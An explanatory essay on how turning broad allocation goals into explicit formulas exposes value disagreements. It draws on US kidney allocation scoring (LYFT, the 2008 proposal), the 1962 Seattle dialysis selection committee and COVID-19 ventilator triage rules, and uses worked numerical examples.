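# When writing an objective down forced institutions to face hidden value disagreements

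## Why institutions agree on goals they have not defined

Institutions that allocate scarce things usually work under a broad goal. A transplant network aims at the "best use" of donated organs, a school district at fair access to its popular schools, and most people can support the goal without asking what it means. When someone has to turn it into an objective, a written rule or formula that ranks outcomes, its supporters often find that they had different things in mind. People who build software, including AI systems, that makes decisions about other people now face this task too. David G. Robinson wrote a history of how the United States redesigned its method for allocating kidneys. In *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he told the Russell Sage Foundation that the people who did that work were doing AI ethics without calling it that.

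### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients with kidney failure, both on dialysis, a treatment in which a machine cleans the blood. The younger patient would live about 10 more years on dialysis and 22 with the transplant, a gain of 12. The older patient would live 2 years on dialysis and 10 with the transplant, a gain of 8. The kidney goes to the younger patient if "best use" means adding the most years of life, and to the older one if it means rescuing whoever would die soonest without it.

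A committee that cares about both can score each patient by taking the years gained from a transplant and subtracting *w* times the years the patient could expect without one. The weight *w* sets how much one consideration counts against the other. The younger patient scores 12 − 10*w* and the older 8 − 2*w*, so they tie at *w* = 0.5. The younger patient ranks first if *w* is lower, and the older if it is higher. Medical findings cannot determine the right value of *w*, so two members can accept every survival figure in the example and still disagree about it. This is a value disagreement, a difference about what matters, or how much, that remains after people agree on the facts.

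A constraint is a limit, separate from the sum, that the rule may not break whatever it would gain. If the committee forbids any use of home addresses, it cannot give points to the patient who lives nearer, even if the shorter trip would make the kidney last longer. Nobody can look up how long a particular patient will live, let alone how good those years will be, so statisticians estimate the survival figures from things a clinic can record, such as age or diabetes. Such an estimate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

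### A mandate without weights

In practice, the United States faces this choice on a large scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) reports over 42,000 US transplants in 2022, with 103,327 people still on the waiting list. In the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, Congress provided for a national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) and required it to set medical criteria and help distribute organs "equitably". The federal health department later added detail in a regulation.

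That regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of organs*, requires the network to develop policies for "equitable allocation". The policies must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote patients' access to transplantation and keep organ placement efficient. The regulation assigns no weights to these requirements, so an advocate for either patient in the invented case could cite it.

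Some of the regulation's provisions are less firm than they look. Policies may not depend on where a candidate lives, except to the extent that the other aims require it, so the aims of best use and avoiding waste can override this limit. The regulation also requires rankings from most to least medically urgent, which would seem to favor the older patient. But a parenthesis allows other approaches to ranking where life-sustaining technology is available, and dialysis qualifies. Ranking by urgency, the one instruction that might have settled the matter, is therefore not mandatory for kidneys.

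The officials who issued the organ transplant rule deliberately set performance goals without specific allocation policies, which they looked to the transplant community to supply (Federal Register, 1998). A year later, they described the rule's purpose as the "most equitable and medically effective use" of organs, and tied effective use to reaching the most urgent patients (Federal Register, 1999). But the transplant network's kidney committee later proposed ranking patients partly by the years of life a transplant would add.

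The United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the OPTN under a federal contract, held that allocation should strive to give "equal consideration" to medical utility, meaning the net benefit to all patients as a group, and to justice, meaning equity in how benefits and burdens fall. Utility might be measured in years of life and justice in years of waiting, and "equal consideration" can't produce a ranking until someone sets a rate of exchange between the two. In OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), the kidney committee reported that the kidney system, unlike those for livers and lungs, had no agreed central goal, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or longer survival after a transplant. By then the system was more than 20 years old and had been ranking patients all that time, increasingly by how long they had waited.

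### Two explanations for the silence

The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that people tend to disguise how they allocate scarce goods needed for survival, because any method degrades a value that the society professes, above all the belief that life has no price. Bobbitt restated the argument in a 2020 article for Time during the pandemic. He separates first-order decisions about how many ventilators to produce from second-order decisions about who gets one. People appeal to efficiency and equality when making second-order decisions, but he thinks neither principle is specific enough to settle them. Efficiency could mean saving the most lives, the most years of life, or enough doctors to treat everyone else. First come, first served looks equal but penalizes people without a doctor or insurance. A lottery ignores what doctors know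 about each patient's chances.

According to the 1978 notice in Kirkus Reviews, *Tragic Choices* examines markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom, and finds each of them untenable. Societies therefore keep changing methods. They adopt one, people object that it slights certain values, a reform follows, and then others object to the reform. The reviewer complained that the book had no theoretical framework for these tensions. The complaint has some merit, because if every method fails and eventually gives way to another, it is hard to say what history would count against the theory.

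Cass Sunstein, also a legal scholar, views the same silence more favorably. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to particulars. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets people who differ show each other respect. The organ mandate has the opposite pattern, with agreement on the abstract goal but little agreement on the particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, observed that people can also agree on an abstract formulation such as freedom of speech while disagreeing about what it requires, and he thinks constitution-making depends on this.

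The designers of a formula cannot rely on either kind of agreement. The formula has to rank every patient, so they cannot settle one case at a time, and it has to produce a number, so they cannot stop at agreeing that the ranking should be "equitable".

The two accounts disagree about whether institutions should state the values they have left unstated. Bobbitt counts honesty among the values that a society gives up when it rations without explicit rules. In Sunstein's view, people who will never agree on first principles may do well to leave them unstated, and institutions sometimes choose vague words to end a dispute. Calabresi and Bobbitt wrote about choices that place a finite value on something people consider beyond value, such as life. Vagueness is just as common when no lives are at stake, and those cases are easier to explain with Sunstein's account.

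A formula does not guarantee candor either. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview, Robinson calls numbers a "moral anesthetic" because an official can explain that another patient had a higher allocation score without mentioning the judgment behind the score. He does not wholly object, since someone has to choose and a number at least lets people act.

### Seattle, 1962: choosing without a rule

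In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a U-shaped Teflon tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so the patient could have dialysis repeatedly. Until then permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. As Sanford recounts in *What Scribner Wrought*, the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. Physicians screened out medically unsuitable patients, and the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among the rest.

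The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) made the committee's members famous in *Life* magazine. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. One of the doctors who briefed them recalled saying frankly that there were no guidelines. The members did set one limit in writing, restricting the pool to residents of Washington State and arguing that state taxpayers had paid for the research. They also listed the factors they would consider: age and sex, marital status and dependents, income and net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential, and references. They gave these factors no weights, and the later organ mandate had none either.

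Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places. The members discussed one woman's lack of money to move to Seattle, then education and numbers of children, then one man's church work. After an hour and a half they picked an aircraft worker with six children and the churchgoer, a small businessman with three. They passed over a chemist, an accountant and the woman who could not afford to move. In the reconstructed exchange, the members never explain how much six children counted against a chemist's training, or whether they would count as much next time.

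The members found this easier than one might expect. The minister said that the right decision had been clear to him every time, and that the principle of the work troubled him more than the practice. This is a clear example of Sunstein's agreement on particulars. Discretion also had advantages. The lawyer thought it useless to try to anticipate the problems of such a new body, and a committee without a formula can respond to problems as they arise.

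It can also depend on things that should not matter. Alexander noted that a candidate's chances depended on who else was dying that season and on how well the family doctor wrote up the case. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the whole method in a 1967 law review article. In passages that Sanford quotes, they accused the committee of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They did not know which selection criterion was best, but they preferred any of those they considered to ad hoc comparisons of social worth. A written rule could have contained the same prejudices, but the members would then have had to publish how many points a candidate got for going to church, and such a rule would probably not have survived press coverage.

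The committee never had to define its goal. Robinson says a public backlash ended the committee. Sanford's account is better documented: selection stopped in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could cover every eligible patient referred to the center. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program, to kidney failure. This relieved doctors and officials of the need to ration by patients' means, according to the National Academies' *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991). In Bobbitt's terms, a first-order decision about how much treatment to provide had made the second-order decision about who would receive it unnecessary. Medicare spending on kidney failure rose from $229 million in 1974 to $23.9 billion in 2007. Donated organs are different because public funding can't produce enough of them.

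### Five kinds of dispute

If the seven members had tried to turn their choices into a rule, they would have found several disagreements mixed together. It helps to separate five of them, because they are settled in different ways.

One kind of disagreement is about ends. Alexander asked whether the more suitable patient was the man who could contribute most to society if he lived or the man who would leave the greatest burden if he died. An educated man with savings ranks high by the first standard and low by the second, and learning more about him won't settle which standard to use.

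People who accept both goals may still disagree about how much each counts. The lawyer believed that the choice should depend on contribution to society, yet he was not sure that a great symphony would matter more to him than the needs of a woman with six children. More thought might not have settled the question. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) defends the view that maximizing health and meeting need both matter, and that the relevant values sometimes do not determine a best distribution. If so, whoever sets a weight is partly making a decision and should not expect to discover the answer.

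Other disagreements are about facts. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six, and the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure. A study could have answered the question, at least roughly, but the answer matters only to someone who already thinks a widow's prospects should count.

People can also disagree about which traits a rule may use. The surgeon took church work as a sign of moral strength, which would help a patient bear the treatment. Someone could accept that churchgoers do better on dialysis and still refuse to give them points for it, and the same is true of sex and net worth. When people agree on such questions, they tend to agree on a constraint. In 2009 a subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on rationing ventilators and, as Sanford reports, ruled out judgments of a person's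 overall worth to society, citing the "public firestorm" over Seattle.

People can also disagree about who should decide, even when they like the rule. Scribner held that doctors were experts on medicine but had no exclusive expertise on ethics. The minister, one of the laymen chosen to decide instead, felt he had no right to make those decisions. In 1998, federal officials gave the question of how to allocate organs to the transplant community, but Robinson thinks everyone affected by a rule should have a voice in it.

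These disputes are easy to mix up, and experts can do so without noticing. The Seattle doctors advised the committee to reject children because the treatment might terrify a child and nobody knew whether a child could grow on the restricted diet. Those were medical reasons, but the doctors added that accepting children would mean rejecting parents who had children of their own. The committee received this judgment about ends as part of a medical briefing.

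Writing a rule can also start a new dispute, because someone has to decide where to draw the line. Alexander gives no sign that any member cared about state residence until the committee needed a way to shrink the pool, and one member admitted that the residence limit was arbitrary. It excluded their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighboring state. Publishing a rule brings in people who had no occasion to object earlier. Bobbitt reports in Time that a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in Queens each withdrew its pandemic rationing protocol once it became public. He does not report what the protesters objected to, so it is unclear whether the protocols exposed an old disagreement or caused a new one.

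A rough test is whether the disagreement would continue after a small change in the rule. The Seattle doctors also wanted to turn away anyone over 45. Raising the limit to 50 would resolve a 46-year-old's complaint, but a 51-year-old would then have the same one. The objection that age should not count at all does not depend on where the limit falls, and people could have made it before anyone proposed a number.

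## Writing the first formula: life-years and donated kidneys

In 2003 the transplant network's board asked for a review of kidney allocation. The existing rule gave patients points for time on the waiting list, for a close tissue match and for being hard to match. According to *The Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, Samana and colleagues, 2013), waiting time became the dominant factor as the gap between supply and demand grew. The waiting list grew from about 29,000 people in 1996 to 76,500 in 2008, while the number of deceased donors rose by only a third between 1996 and 2005. Waiting time could become dominant without anyone changing the weights, because a fixed bonus matters less when patients' waiting times are further apart. The four-point bonus for being hard to match was worth roughly four years of waiting, enough to put a patient ahead of an otherwise similar one who had waited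 two years longer, but not one who had waited ten years longer.

The rule plainly favored patients who had waited longer, but nobody had defended that preference as the purpose of the system. This helps explain why the kidney committee found that the system had no agreed central goal.

The committee declined to copy the goals used to allocate livers or lungs. Since 2002, livers had gone to the candidates most likely to die while waiting, and lung allocation considered that risk together with survival in the first year after a transplant. But dialysis keeps kidney patients alive, and many who die on the list die of heart disease or diabetes. A rule that prioritized urgency would also make patients who could benefit greatly stay on dialysis until they deteriorated. The committee settled on providing equitable access while improving recipients' outcomes. Both goals were already in the federal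 regulation, so the committee still had to decide how much weight to give each.

### From Dallas to a score

The committee measured outcomes by life years from transplant (LYFT), which is a patient's expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival on dialysis. At a public forum in Dallas in February 2007, the committee asked for comments on a plan that would rank patients for most kidneys by LYFT alone. The plan would still allocate kidneys from older or sicker donors mainly by waiting time. In simulations, it added more years of life than any other plan the committee reviewed, and it substantially cut the number of transplants for older patients.

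Candidates told the committee that they wanted a way to rise in the ranking over time. Some people warned that patients with low LYFT scores might otherwise lose hope and even stop dialysis.

The obvious answer was to add points for years on dialysis, but it wasn't clear how many. A later report by the statisticians who ran the simulations, *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee* (Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues, 2010), lists the values they tried. One point per dialysis year eliminated half of the extra benefit, so they also tried a tenth, a fifth and a half of a point.

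They also tried making the weight depend on the quality of the kidney, so that LYFT would count most for the best kidneys and dialysis time for the worst. In different runs, the weight on dialysis time equaled the quality index, its square or its cube, so for a kidney in the middle of the scale, dialysis time would get 50, 25 or 12.5 percent of the weight. There is no medical reason to prefer one of these curves, and the simulation plan left the committee to choose the best trade-off.

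### How the 2008 score worked

In September 2008 the committee published this score for comment:

score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − DPI) + dialysis years × (0.8 × DPI + 0.2) + CPRA × 4/100

DPI, the donor profile index, runs from 0 for the kidneys likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. Dialysis years count from the start of treatment, whereas the old rule counted from the day a patient joined the list, which could depend on where the patient lived and how soon a doctor referred them. CPRA (calculated panel reactive antibody) is the percentage of donors whose kidneys a patient's immune system would probably reject. The old rule gave four points to patients above 80 percent and nothing to those between 21 and 79, and the new term replaced that step with a sliding scale.

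Suppose patient A would gain 10 years from a transplant and has spent 2 years on dialysis. Patient B would gain 3.6 years, OPTN's figure for a 55-year-old with diabetes, and has spent 8 years on dialysis. Both have a CPRA of zero. For a kidney with a DPI of 0.1, A scores 10 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.28 = 7.76, and B scores 3.6 × 0.72 + 8 × 0.28 = 4.83.

| DPI of the kidney | Weight on LYFT | Weight on dialysis years | Patient A | Patient B |
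|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 7.76 | 4.83 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5.20 | 6.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.64 | 7.65 |

The order reverses at a DPI of about 0.40. The example holds each patient's LYFT fixed, although the network would have recalculated it for each kidney. For the very best kidneys, one year of life gained counts as much as four years of dialysis. A year of each counts equally at a DPI of 0.375, and life-years have no weight for the very worst kidneys.

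The committee thereby avoided choosing a single weight between medical benefit and fairness, but the people who had waited longest would have had their strongest claim on the kidneys expected to fail soonest. The committee had a medical reason for this. Under the old rule, long-lasting kidneys often went to people who died with the kidney still working, while other patients outlived their kidneys and needed another transplant. Someone who accepts that reason can still object that eight years on dialysis should count for as much toward a long-lasting kidney as toward a short-lived one.

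The weights had a side effect that is easy to miss. The hardest-to-match patients got four points whatever the kidney's quality, but a year of dialysis earned more points for a worse kidney. The four points were therefore worth about 14 years of dialysis for a good kidney (0.1) and about 4 years for a poor one (0.9). There is no obvious reason why being hard to match should count for three times as many years of waiting when the kidney is good.

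The committee kept dialysis time at 20 percent even for the best kidneys to protect living donation, not to guarantee a minimum of fairness. After an earlier policy gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35, fewer children received kidneys from living donors, presumably because a good kidney would soon arrive anyway. The committee feared that families of adults with very high LYFT would respond the same way. It considered making everyone wait for a set period but had no evidence for how long that should be, so it capped LYFT's share at 80 percent instead.

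### Judgments inside the estimate

The LYFT term also contains choices. For example, the committee counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis. This second factor of 0.8 is unrelated to the cap. The committee took it from published studies of people on the waiting list, and the studies agreed closely.

The quality factor widens the younger patient's lead in the earlier invented example, even though it seems like a concession to people who suffer on dialysis. If the new kidney lasts for life, the younger patient's gain rises from 12 years to 22 − 8 = 14, and the older patient's rises from 8 years to 10 − 1.6 = 8.4. The younger patient's gain rises more because that patient has more bad years to replace. The quality factor adds points for years a patient could expect without a transplant, which is the same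 as setting the earlier example's weight *w* at −0.2.

Wolfe and colleagues list a simulation that adjusted scores in the opposite direction, subtracting 0.2 points for each year a patient could expect to live on the waiting list. This was meant to give higher priority to people with little time left. For the two invented patients, it would exactly cancel the quality factor. The published score kept the quality factor and omitted this adjustment.

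The committee also had to decide how many years ahead to count. It tested limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, ignoring anything that happened later, and found that the choice affected who got priority. Over 10 years, the younger hypothetical patient gains nothing, because they would survive the whole period with or without a transplant, while the older one gains 8 years. Over 15 years, the younger patient gains 5 years and the older one still gains 8. Over 20 years, the younger patient gains 10 years, more than the older one's 8.

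The committee chose median survival, the point at which half of a group of similar patients has died. It argued that a cutoff was inappropriate because recipients live a relatively long time, and that medians are statistically stable. These are good reasons for someone who wants to count all the years, but not for someone who thinks dying within two years is worse, however many years the other patient could gain later. The federal health department was using a five-year horizon in its targets for the transplant program, but the committee did not take that as a recommendation.

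Another option was to give distant years less weight, as health economists often do. The statisticians planned a run that discounted future years by 3 percent a year, following World Health Organization guidelines, but had not completed it by January 2010. That rate would reduce the invented patients' gains from 12 and 8 years to about 7.4 and 6.6. The younger patient would still come first for a very good kidney, but a small difference in dialysis time could reverse the order.

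The committee gave technical reasons for leaving patients' race and insurance status out of LYFT. It thought hospitals could not record race consistently, and it listed insurance among the variables that failed at least one of its tests for objectivity, statistical significance, clinical importance and data quality. These reasons would no longer apply if hospitals kept better records, or if insurance turned out to predict survival well. Most people who oppose ranking patients by race or insurance would still oppose it then, because they want it ruled out whatever the data show. The committee also applied its technical reasons inconsistently. The donor's race was one of the 13 inputs to the donor profile index, and it is unclear why a hospital could record race reliably for a donor but not for a patient.

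### Who would have gained and lost

The committee compared more than 30 allocation models by simulation. It projected that the published score would add 3,402 life-years in its first year, raising the total benefit of transplants by about 7 percent. The average recipient would gain 5.7 years instead of 5.3.

The same simulation showed a much larger increase, 10,268, in the total years recipients would live after their transplants. Most of that increase probably reflects a change in who would get the kidneys, since younger and healthier recipients would live longer with or without a transplant. LYFT subtracts survival on dialysis, so it doesn't count the years they would have lived anyway, which is a strength of the measure.

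| Group | Share of transplants, old rule | Projected share, 2008 score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Over 65 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Diabetic, 50 or older | 20% | 12% |
| African American | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 47.4% | 41.1% |

The committee wrote that it had evaluated the score to make sure no group benefited at another's expense. This is impossible with a fixed number of kidneys, and Friedewald and colleagues state that any change in the rule moves kidneys between groups. Under the score, the share of transplants going to people aged 50 and over would have fallen from half to 38 percent.

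In fairness to the committee, this score left older patients with one of the largest shares among the rules it tested that combined LYFT with dialysis time. Later modeling that Friedewald and colleagues report gives an idea of what it had turned down. Allocating purely for life-years across the whole country would have gained about 34,000 years from each year's transplants, with only 10 percent of them going to people of 50 and over. Keeping allocation local would have lowered the gain to about 26,000 years and raised the older group's share to 29 percent. (These simulations differ from the 2008 ones, so the totals are not comparable with 3,402.)

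The committee excluded patients' race from the formula, so race could not directly affect anyone's score, but it did influence which formula the committee preferred. The projected increase for minority patients was the highest of any system the committee considered, and it named this as one of the deciding reasons for its choice. Counting from the start of dialysis may have contributed to the increase, since patients would no longer lose time by being referred late. The proposal also opened some type A kidneys to patients with blood type B, most of whom belong to minorities.

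The 2008 score combined life-years with other terms, and its overall effect on minority patients was favorable. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, a legal article, cites evidence that a rule aimed only at quality-adjusted life expectancy would instead lower the priority of African American patients, because their transplants fail more often.

### Was the score measuring health or age?

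The committee expected critics to say that its score discriminated by age. It replied in advance that age was only one of many factors it used to determine health, along with conditions such as diabetes or hypertension. It insisted that "Health status is always the factor that is being measured."

This reply is partly right. Age alone did not determine a patient's LYFT, and a young patient with diabetes could score lower than an older one without it. The committee had also reviewed a rule that matched patients to donors by age alone, and rejected it partly because it ignored such illnesses. LYFT even helped older patients somewhat, because many of them would not live long on dialysis.

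But age at the time of the offer was an input to LYFT in its own right. The committee offered a patient's hypertension as an example, but it had considered hypertension as an input and dropped it, along with angina, previous cancers, and diseases of the blood vessels in the brain and limbs. Older people have more of these conditions, so age had to stand in for them. A healthy 68-year-old would have lost points for heart disease that other people of that age have.

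If age were only a substitute for missing medical information, its effect should fade as the information improves. Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, recalculated LYFT with newer data and adjusted for several of the illnesses that the committee had omitted. Among patients with the same diabetes status, weight category and time on dialysis, the younger groups still gained more. They estimated a gain of 6.3 years for a White man aged 55 to 60, and an average of 2 years for people aged 71 or older. The gap between these figures is only a rough guide, because the first describes a particular kind of patient and the second a whole age group. A transplant helped at every age they studied, but even a healthy old person has fewer years left to gain. The committee's reply therefore misdescribes its formula, which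 measured the years of life a transplant could add, a number that depends on age as well as health.

The formula may still have been fair. Its defenders can say that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, and that a person who dies at 30 loses more than one who dies at 70. They can add that everyone is young at some point, so a preference for the young treats people equally over a lifetime. Opponents can answer that each patient stands to lose the only life they have, and has an equal claim to the rest of it, however short.

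The argument about whole lifetimes has a weakness here, because most people do not need a kidney when they are young. In Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), David Robinson, the historian of the kidney redesign, described a patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that slowly destroys the kidneys. The patient had made their kidneys last longer through healthy habits, and complained that a preference for younger recipients would penalize them for it. Stanford HAI connects the complaint with a later proposal that used age more openly, but the complaint also applies to LYFT. Someone who delays kidney failure by ten years joins the list ten years older, with fewer years to gain and no time on dialysis.

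Specialists disagree about this as well. In *Defining the ethical considerations surrounding kidney transplantation*, many experts in transplants for older people called it unfair to favor patients who would live a long time with the organ. Yet most also agreed that giving the healthiest organs to the healthiest candidates was fair when organs were scarce. Allocation under either description can affect older patients in much the same way. The legal article goes further, arguing that under European human rights law, courts could treat the use of longevity as direct discrimination because it tracks age so closely.

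Almost nobody objects to using age as such. The 2008 plan kept a separate priority for patients who joined the list before turning 18, because kidney failure disrupts growth and Congress had told the network to consider children's needs. In *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, Engen and Barletta (2026) accept a recognized duty to put children first and ask whether that priority should stop at a fixed birthday or fade gradually. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a recent article, argues for matching adult donors and recipients by age too, on the grounds that older patients turn down older kidneys and then compete for younger ones.

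### Rankings that changed with every kidney

The committee had criticized the old rule as unpredictable because hospitals didn't know who would be called and so had trouble keeping patients' medical tests up to date. Its own score would have made predicting this harder in one respect, because a patient would no longer have had a single place in line. In the worked example, patient A is ahead of B for a kidney with an index of 0.38 but behind B for one with an index of 0.41. Neither could learn their position until a donor died and the network calculated the index.

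Some patients' scores for the best kidneys might also have fallen while they waited, even though the committee had included dialysis time to give patients hope. Wolfe and colleagues observe that LYFT tends to fall as a candidate ages on the list. The committee wanted people to move up over time, so some simulations froze LYFT at its value on the day of listing, but the published score let it change. For a kidney at 0.1, another year on dialysis added 0.28 points, and a drop in LYFT of about 0.4 years would cancel that.

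The calculation was also hard to check. LYFT had 17 inputs, and a patient who disagreed with the result would have needed the underlying statistical model to see how it was reached. Even someone who accepted life-years as a goal had reason to question the accuracy of the estimates. In *Risk, Prognosis, and Unintended Consequences in Kidney Allocation*, Hippen, Thistlethwaite and Ross (2011) argued that the committee's next plan also relied on unvalidated models, which could unfairly reduce some patients' chances of a transplant and inappropriately benefit others.

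The score never took effect. The committee held its second public forum in St. Louis on January 26, 2009, with LYFT and the donor index as the main topics. At the forum, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons asked the committee to simulate a much simpler rule, under which kidneys from donors under 35 would go to candidates under 35. After considering the feedback, the committee voted to examine alternatives. The rule the network finally adopted uses predicted survival after a transplant, without subtracting survival on dialysis. It uses this prediction only to decide who comes first for the best fifth of kidneys.

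## Deciding which predictions may count: triage scores in the pandemic

In March 2020, US states and hospitals had weeks, not the years the kidney committee had, to decide who would get a ventilator if there were too few for the COVID-19 patients who needed one. Like the committee, most of them used predicted survival. People soon disagreed about whether a rule may consider only a patient's chance of leaving the hospital alive, or also how long the patient is expected to live afterward.

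### From organ failure to priority points

Most triage plans started from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). A doctor grades six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting) from 0 for normal to 4 for severe failure, then adds the grades. A higher total means a higher risk of dying soon. The kidney grade depends largely on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The brain grade comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which records how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. The plans used the total as a proxy for the patient's chance of surviving to discharge.

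The most widely copied rule came from the University of Pittsburgh. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) sets out the version dated March 26. The rule converts a patient's SOFA score into one to four points, then adds points for other illnesses. Patients with the lowest totals go first.

| Points | SOFA score | Other illness |
|---|---|---|
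| 1 | below 6 | |
| 2 | 6–8 | major condition that substantially shortens long-term survival |
| 3 | 9–11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | condition likely to cause death within a year |

Examples of major conditions include moderate Alzheimer's disease, cancer with an expected survival of under ten years, and end-stage kidney disease in people under 75. A dialysis patient could therefore lose priority twice, once through the creatinine grade in SOFA and again through the points added for a major condition.

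Suppose patient A has a SOFA score of 7 and a cancer that will probably leave them about four more years to live. A gets 2 points for organ failure and 2 for the cancer, a total of 4. Patient B has worse organ failure, with a SOFA score of 10, but no other serious illness, and gets 3 points. The lower total has priority, so B goes first. Without the points for cancer, A would have 2 and would go first. If a major condition added one point instead of two, A and B would tie.

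The boundaries between the bands mattered too. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), dated March 21, assigned two points to a SOFA score of 9. Five days later, the same score was assigned three points, though such a patient's chances had not changed. States that wrote their own rules drew the lines elsewhere. New York's lowest tier began at a SOFA score of 12 and Maryland's at 15, according to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*.

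The four points for a condition likely to cause death within a year outweigh the whole SOFA scale, whose best and worst bands differ by only three points. A patient with mild organ failure and less than a year to live scores 1 + 4 = 5, while a patient in the worst band with no other illness scores 4. On raw totals, every patient with the one-year prognosis ranks behind every patient with no listed condition, even if the patient with that prognosis is much more likely to survive the hospital stay.

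### The most lives or the most years

Suppose that with a ventilator, 70 of every 100 patients like A would leave the hospital alive and live four more years, while 50 of every 100 patients like B would survive and live 30 more. Nobody in either group would survive without a ventilator. Treating 100 patients like A saves 70 lives and 280 years of life, while treating 100 like B saves 50 lives and 1,500 years. With the added points, triage therefore saves 1,220 more years of life but 20 fewer lives.

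White and Lo made this choice openly. They called maximizing the number of survivors a "thin conception" of doing the greatest good for the greatest number, and set out to save life-years as well. Three months later, a working group of doctors and ethicists from six California campuses made the opposite choice. The University of California's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) ranks patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness and excludes life-years, which the group thought might be biased. The group described its aim in nearly the same words as White and Lo, as the greatest medical benefit for the greatest number of patients, but its ranking puts A and B in the opposite order.

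For *Rationing with Respect to Age during a Pandemic* (2021), Scire, Jeong and colleagues searched every state and Washington, D.C., between April and June 2020 for an official plan for rationing critical care. They found plans in 35 states and sorted them by how each rule treated age and survival, regardless of the terms it used.

| What the plan considered | States |
|---|---|
| Survival up to about one year | 7 |
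| Survival for one to five years | 7 |
| Total life-years | 13 |
| A cutoff by age | 1 |
| General principles only | 7 |

Twenty-one of the 35 plans used age or life-years, and 17 of those made it a primary consideration. Only Kentucky had an age cutoff, which allowed hospitals to exclude everyone over 85. Nine plans used the term "life-years", and between them they applied it in four different ways. Pennsylvania adopted the Pittsburgh model in full, and Massachusetts, Oklahoma, North Carolina and New Jersey built it into their plans. Copying the model saved time in an emergency, but several states also adopted a trade-off between saving more lives and saving more years of life that a few people had chosen for a hospital policy.

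Scire and colleagues treated survival of up to a year as a measure of whether treatment works, and considered the use of any longer period to be rationing by age or life-years. Other researchers set the cutoff much closer to discharge, so the same rule can count as short-term in one review and long-term in another.

### Objections from disability groups

Washington State had recommended only palliative care for patients with "loss of reserves in energy, physical ability, cognition and general health". In March 2020 disability groups complained to the federal health department about the state's draft plan, according to Route Fifty's *States, Hospitals Grapple With Medical Rationing* (2020). The department's Office for Civil Rights responded with a bulletin on March 28. A passage quoted in *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* ruled out denying care because of stereotypes or judgments about quality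 of life or a person's relative worth. The quoted passage leaves open whether a short life expectancy may count.

The office then reviewed individual states' plans. *No protocol and no liability* reports that Alabama's 2010 plan allegedly discriminated by intellectual disability and by strict age cutoffs. The office closed that case on April 8, 2020, after Alabama removed the provisions. In Pennsylvania, an advocacy group objected to a draft based on the Pittsburgh model because it counted expected life-years. Scire and colleagues report that the state then limited its main criteria to survival within five years, deleted the list of conditions and added a statement against discrimination, and the office closed the case. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) lists another agreement, with Arizona, in May 2021.

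*Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) counts at least five states whose plans the office acted on. It reports that the office told states to stop excluding whole categories of patients, and to stop considering long-term survival or how much treatment a patient would need. Pennsylvania nevertheless kept its five-year limit. Closing a complaint settled what one state would do, but left unclear how far ahead triage rules in general could consider a patient's survival.

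Disability groups accepted some uses of prediction. Ne'eman and colleagues, in *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards* (2021), accept ranking patients by their chance of surviving to discharge, because that is part of the purpose of emergency care. They object to predicting survival beyond discharge because poverty and discrimination shorten lives, and a doctor at the bedside can't tell whether they have reduced a particular patient's life expectancy. Survival also depends on which research society has chosen to fund. Activism brought research money for HIV and cystic fibrosis, for example, and patients then lived longer.

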